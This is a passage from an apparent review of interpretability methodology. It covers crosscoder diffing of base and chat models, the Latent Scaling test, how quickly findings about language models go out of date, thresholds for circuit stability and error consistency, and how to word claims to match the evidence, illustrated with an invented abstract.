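The other is latent decoupling, in which the base model has the concept but the crosscoder represents it there with other features. Suppose the concept is equally strong in both models and f is 1. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2, and so does a pair of chat-only and base-only features, each with one direction of length 1. The training loss therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder may split a common concept into two features that each appear unique to one model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that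 pointed in exactly the same direction.

### Testing whether a feature is unique

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiplier, β, that makes the feature explain the base model's activations as well as possible. It does the same for the chat model and calculates the ratio

ν = β_base/β_chat.

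A ratio near zero means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both models. The ratio would be 0.3 in the shrinkage example and 1 in the decoupling example. Minder and colleagues also calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, where decoupling shows up, and the part it misses, where shrinkage shows up. They counted a feature as chat-specific if its ratio was below 0.5 for the reconstructed part and below 0.2 for the missing part.

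The researchers applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The original type of crosscoder had found 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no length penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text. A shared feature takes one of those places and two separate features take two, so splitting a common concept leaves less room for other features. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed. The cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.2 are a matter of judgement, but the BatchTopK crosscoder had more passing features at every cutoff the researchers tried.

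Minder and colleagues supported the result with an intervention. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran these through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's normal output. They did this separately for the half of the features with the highest Δ scores and the half with the lowest. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the high-scoring half closed 50 percent of the gap near the start of a reply, and the low-scoring half closed 6 percent. For the original crosscoder, the high-scoring half did no better than the other, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the original crosscoder's features by Latent Scaling instead of Δ did identify the useful ones.

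The original conclusion was therefore partly right. Chat training did produce features that the base model seems to lack, including some that respond to false statements by the user and several that respond to different kinds of harmful request. But the count of such features was far too high, and the training loss produced the neat separation of Δ scores. The dictionaries were also incomplete, since adding every feature from either type of crosscoder closed only 59 percent of the gap between the models' outputs over whole replies.

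A feature that passes Latent Scaling may be a concept that chat training created or an existing one that now responds to different text. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish the two. The main experiment compares one base model with one chat model, so it can't show which features would reappear if the developer repeated the chat training.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model and fixes the other model's direction at zero for those features. This removes the pressure to share features, which can hide real differences between the models. But it also assumes that the reserved features are exclusive to one model, and they would exist even if the two models were identical. A test like Latent Scaling is still needed to find out whether the other model has the same concept.

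The number of unique features also depends on the cutoff. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each piece of text, with a dense model, which uses all of them. It counts features as model-specific if Δ is below 0.3 or above 0.7, and finds many more for the dense model. Minder and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.9. At 0.9, a feature's direction in one model is 20 percent as long as in the other, but at 0.7 it is 60 percent as long. Some features that the 2026 study counts as specific to one model may therefore contribute substantially to the other.

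### Findings that were true of older models

A finding can also stop applying because the models change. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language-model behaviour on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across the models' release dates and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026.

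Of the re-examined findings, 44 percent had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the effect remained. Another 34 percent had weakened, 16 percent had persisted and 6 percent had strengthened. Most of the expired findings described errors that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters or overlooking facts in the middle of a long document.

These figures do not mean that 44 percent of the original studies were wrong. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55 percent of the citations ChatGPT produced with GPT-3.5 were fake. Queen and Zou's finding that recent models rarely invent citations doesn't cast doubt on that measurement, because it concerns different models. In contrast, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed the same trained Clock network as the original study and disputed its account of what the network was doing.

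*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) uses the term "claim currency" for whether a conclusion still has appropriate support after models and tools change. One study in its audit was published three days after acceptance, but the newest model it tested was already about 287 days old. A claim about "language models" can lose support this way even if the original study was sound, but a claim about two named models does not.

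### Outcomes

The table also includes the re-test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis by Gröger and colleagues.

| Original claim | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two attention designs learn different algorithms for modular addition | Shape of first-layer activations in the original networks, and distances between designs over hundreds of new ones | Two separate algorithms now look unlikely, but the designs still differ and nobody has shown equivalence |
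| People's errors are more consistent with each other's than with vision models' | Resampling the trials | Holds, though differences in accuracy may explain part of the gap |
| Some vision models make more human-like errors than others | Resampling the trials | The broad ranking holds, but the order of close neighbours is uncertain |
| A chat model has thousands of features that its base model lacks | Latent Scaling and interventions | Most of the features failed, but a different training method found many that passed |
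| Better networks converge on one representation | Similarity scores corrected for width and depth | Convergence holds for which inputs are close together, with little evidence for the overall arrangement |

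## What to report, and how strong a claim the evidence allows

Most proposed standards for explanations cover a single model, so a study that compares two training recipes has to extend them. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on metrics for judging explanations, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use.

### Two numerical thresholds

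Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share 89 percent of their edges.

The index depends on the size of the circuits. Two nine-edge circuits that differ by one edge share eight of ten distinct edges and score exactly 0.8, so smaller circuits that differ by one edge score below 0.8. But two random circuits that each keep 90 percent of a network's edges would score about 0.82. Researchers should therefore also report the overlap between random circuits of the same size.

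A circuit can also be stable but wrong. When Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on subject-verb agreement in the instruction-tuned Llama, four of the circuits had an index above 0.8 with the median circuit. But all seven disagreed with the full model on about three-quarters of inputs.

The threshold is for a single model, and resampling inputs does not show how much retraining would change its circuit.

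Klein and colleagues set a minimum of 1,000 trials and a target accuracy of about 75 percent for comparisons based on error consistency. These standards suit a claim about two fixed classifiers, but they don't cover retraining or explanations.

When researchers compare people with several models of differing accuracy, Klein and colleagues instead recommend that the people be right only half the time. Suppose two models each copy a person's result, right or wrong, on 20 percent of images and answer independently on the rest. One model is 90 percent accurate overall and the other 60 percent. If the person is 75 percent accurate, the models' error consistency with that person is 0.25 and 0.17, even though both copy equally often. If the person is 50 percent accurate, both values are 0.20. The 75 percent target therefore works best when the models being compared are about equally accurate.

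### Rules for reporting

Thresholds can't resolve a disagreement about what two studies measured. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues call for shared guidelines that set minimum requirements, but warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

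*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a more detailed proposal, in which researchers would first state the target, including the behaviour, the inputs, the type of explanation and the measure of error. They would then report how much error remains in their explanation, whether other explanations fit equally well, how uncertain the result is, how it compares with a null hypothesis, and how far the claim extends.

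This workflow is for explaining one system. A comparison also needs each model's remaining error, and the average explanation distance within recipe A, within recipe B and between the two. The workflow doesn't prevent researchers from choosing a target that favours their preferred conclusion, as the paper acknowledges, but readers can at least see the choice.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers should say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They also report no such section in 30 more papers, but that is weak evidence because the people checking saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

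The rule is especially useful for comparisons, because an assumption that fails in only one model can look like a difference in reasoning. Suppose models A and B rely equally on a pathway, but B has a backup that switches on when a researcher disables that pathway. The intervention will change A's answers more than B's, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that B hardly used the pathway.

| Standard | What it covers | What a comparison of recipes also needs |
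|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples | A circuit in one model | Overlap between models and between training runs |
| At least 1,000 trials, accuracy near 75 percent | Errors of two fixed classifiers | Several training runs, and explanations |
| Target, remaining error, uncertainty, null hypothesis and scope | An explanation of one system | Remaining error for both models, and distances within and between recipes |
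| Stated causal assumptions | A causal claim about one model | Evidence that the assumptions hold in both models |

### Matching the wording to the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels. The lowest is association, such as a probe's ability to predict an output from activations. The second is intervention, where changing the activations changes the output on average. The highest is the counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened on one particular input if an activation had been different. This level also includes claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique.

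Joshi and colleagues used language models to label 186 claims from 50 papers, and about half of the claims had wording that could imply more than the method supported. The exact share is uncertain because it ranged from 34 to 66 percent across seven labellers, whose agreement about the strength of the wording fell below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. They stress that the result concerns language and does not show that the findings are wrong.

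It is safer to describe what the researchers changed and measured than to rely on a list of approved verbs, because the same verb can be classified in different ways. The labellers' instructions put "encodes" at the highest level, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer researchers classes "X encodes Y" as an association. Adding "may" does not lower the level, since the labellers' instructions put "may encode" at the same level as "encodes".

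The three levels concern the type of evidence, but what a comparison can show also depends on the number of training runs. In the next table, recipes A and B produce models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Keywords are words from a fixed list, such as "awful". In every row, the models are equally accurate and the difference is significant in a test with the right unit of replication.

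| Evidence | Strongest sentence it permits | Sentence it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| One model per side | "On reviews like these, this model A gives keywords a smaller share of attribution than this model B." | "Recipe A produces models that give keywords less attribution." |
| Several runs per side | "On average, recipe A's models give keywords a smaller share of attribution than recipe B's." | "The difference does not depend on the attribution method." |
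| Several runs and a second method | "Two methods with different assumptions both rate keywords as less important in recipe A's models." | "Changing the keywords would change fewer of the answers from recipe A's models." |
| Several runs and an intervention | "Replacing keywords with neutral words changes fewer answers from recipe A's models than from recipe B's." | "Recipe A's models rely on context instead of keywords." |

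Even the intervention doesn't show that a model relies on context, because a model that relies less on keywords may rely on something else, such as the length of the review. The intervention also changes only the input, so it can't show which internal parts of the model process the keywords. That would require changing the activations.

### Reviewing an invented abstract

Consider this abstract from an invented study:

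> Two sentiment classifiers reach similar accuracy in different ways. Attributions on 2,000 film reviews show that model A relies on context and model B on keywords (p < 0.001). Pretraining on dialogue therefore teaches models to reason from context.

A reviewer could ask the following questions in order. The answers come from the body of the invented paper.

1. Is the claim about two models or two recipes? It is about both, because the conclusion about dialogue concerns how to train models in general.
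2. How many runs did each recipe have, and did the recipes differ in any other way? There was one run of each, and A also had a larger vocabulary. The conclusion about dialogue therefore fails, however many reviews the study used.
3. Are the models equally accurate, and do their explanations concern the same output? Their accuracies are 92 and 91 percent, and all the attributions explain the score for "positive".
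4. What did the researchers measure? They measured the share of attribution on 300 listed keywords, which was 44 percent for A and 56 percent for B. They called everything else "context", including actors' names and punctuation, so they have no evidence about context itself.
5. Did both models get the same explanation method and settings? Yes, the researchers used integrated gradients with the same baseline, but they tried no other baseline.
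6. What did the significance test count as one observation? It counted every word. With the review as the unit, and a standard deviation of 30 points in the difference from review to review, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-point difference is 10.7 to 13.3. The difference between these two models is still clear.
7. Does a second method agree, and did the researchers change the keywords to see whether the answers changed? They did neither.

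The order saves work. Once the reviewer knows that each recipe had only one run, no answer to the later questions can rescue the claim about dialogue. The evidence supports a narrower abstract:

> On film reviews, integrated gradients assigned 44 percent of the attribution to listed sentiment words in model A and 56 percent in model B, a difference of 12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 10.7 to 13.3). The models had similar accuracy. Each came from a single training run, so the effect of dialogue pretraining is unknown. The study also did not test whether the models' answers depend on these words.

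To make the original claim testable, the researchers could follow an example in Leavitt and Morcos (2020), *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. The example starts with the hypothesis that neurons selective for particular features are "the foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague for any experiment to contradict. Leavitt and Morcos rewrite the hypothesis in steps until it includes two experiments, with the results that would favour single neurons and those that would favour patterns spread across many neurons.

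For the film reviews, one experiment could add "not" to sentences such as "The acting was awful", which changes the context but keeps the keyword. A second could replace "awful" with a neutral word. If A relies more on context and B more on keywords, adding "not" should affect A more and replacing "awful" should affect B more. If both models respond about equally to both changes, the claim is wrong for sentences like these. Training several models with each of two recipes that differ only in the dialogue data could then test the conclusion about pretraining.

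### Objections to statistical standards

Some researchers worry that formal tests would stifle exploration. *The Dead Salmons* exempts work that generates hypotheses, and Lan and colleagues think a free-form start was good for the field. But a researcher who looks through 50 features and then tests the most striking one on the same runs will tend to overestimate the difference. With ten runs per recipe, the researcher could explore five from each and test the resulting hypothesis on the remaining five from each, which is enough for a permutation test to give a p-value as low as 0.008.

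Better explanation methods reduce the noise that comes from the explainer, but they may not remove the need for statistics. *The Dead Salmons* argues that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity or comparing it with a random baseline, are themselves statistical remedies. And if two runs of one recipe rely on different features, even a perfect method would give them different explanations, so the researcher would still need several runs.

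Others argue that an explanation's usefulness matters more than statistical significance. A significant difference can indeed be too small to matter, so a study should report the size of any difference it finds. A company that only wants to know which of two models is easier to monitor can measure how many errors its monitor catches in each, without making any claim about reasoning.

But usefulness also needs testing, and *The Dead Salmons* points out that a benchmark for it can mislead if it has no null hypothesis or estimate of uncertainty. Joshi and colleagues add that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if the method has found something that also matters outside that task. They cite probes built on sparse features that failed when the data changed.

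### When retraining costs too much

The most practical objection is that few researchers can afford to retrain a large model even once. That is a good reason to make a narrower claim, because the cost of the missing runs doesn't change what a single run can show. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, replies similarly to the objection that most models have no alternative seeds, and points to open collections of models that have them.

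Several cheaper options can answer part of the question:

| Option | What it can show | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Train small versions of both recipes with several seeds | Whether the difference exceeds the seed-to-seed spread at that size | Whether the same holds for large models |
| Fine-tune each pretrained model with several seeds | How much fine-tuning changes the explanations | Variation from pretraining |
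| Resample stored activations or scores | Uncertainty from the choice of inputs | All variation from training, and types of input outside the sample |
| Compare each model with partly randomised copies | Whether the trained weights contribute to the result | Whether the recipes differ |

Resampling often takes very little compute. Storing a score for each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges on 1,000 sentences takes about 130 megabytes. A researcher can then average the scores within each of 100 resamples and select a circuit from each, without running the model again. Resampling a probe's data takes somewhat more work, because the researcher has to refit the probe each time.

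Trott's own study shows that researchers can learn a lot from small, existing models. It covered nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ran on a laptop. Trott looked for attention heads that focus on the immediately preceding token. These heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in every size, but their position in the network varied much more between seeds than their timing did. A study of one seed could therefore have estimated the timing well but misled readers about the position.

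In larger models, the heads also tended to develop earlier and attend more strongly to the preceding token. This comparison includes 36 training runs but only four model sizes from one family, so the trend might not hold for other families. Trott also notes that the study measured where the heads attend but didn't test how they affect the models' predictions.
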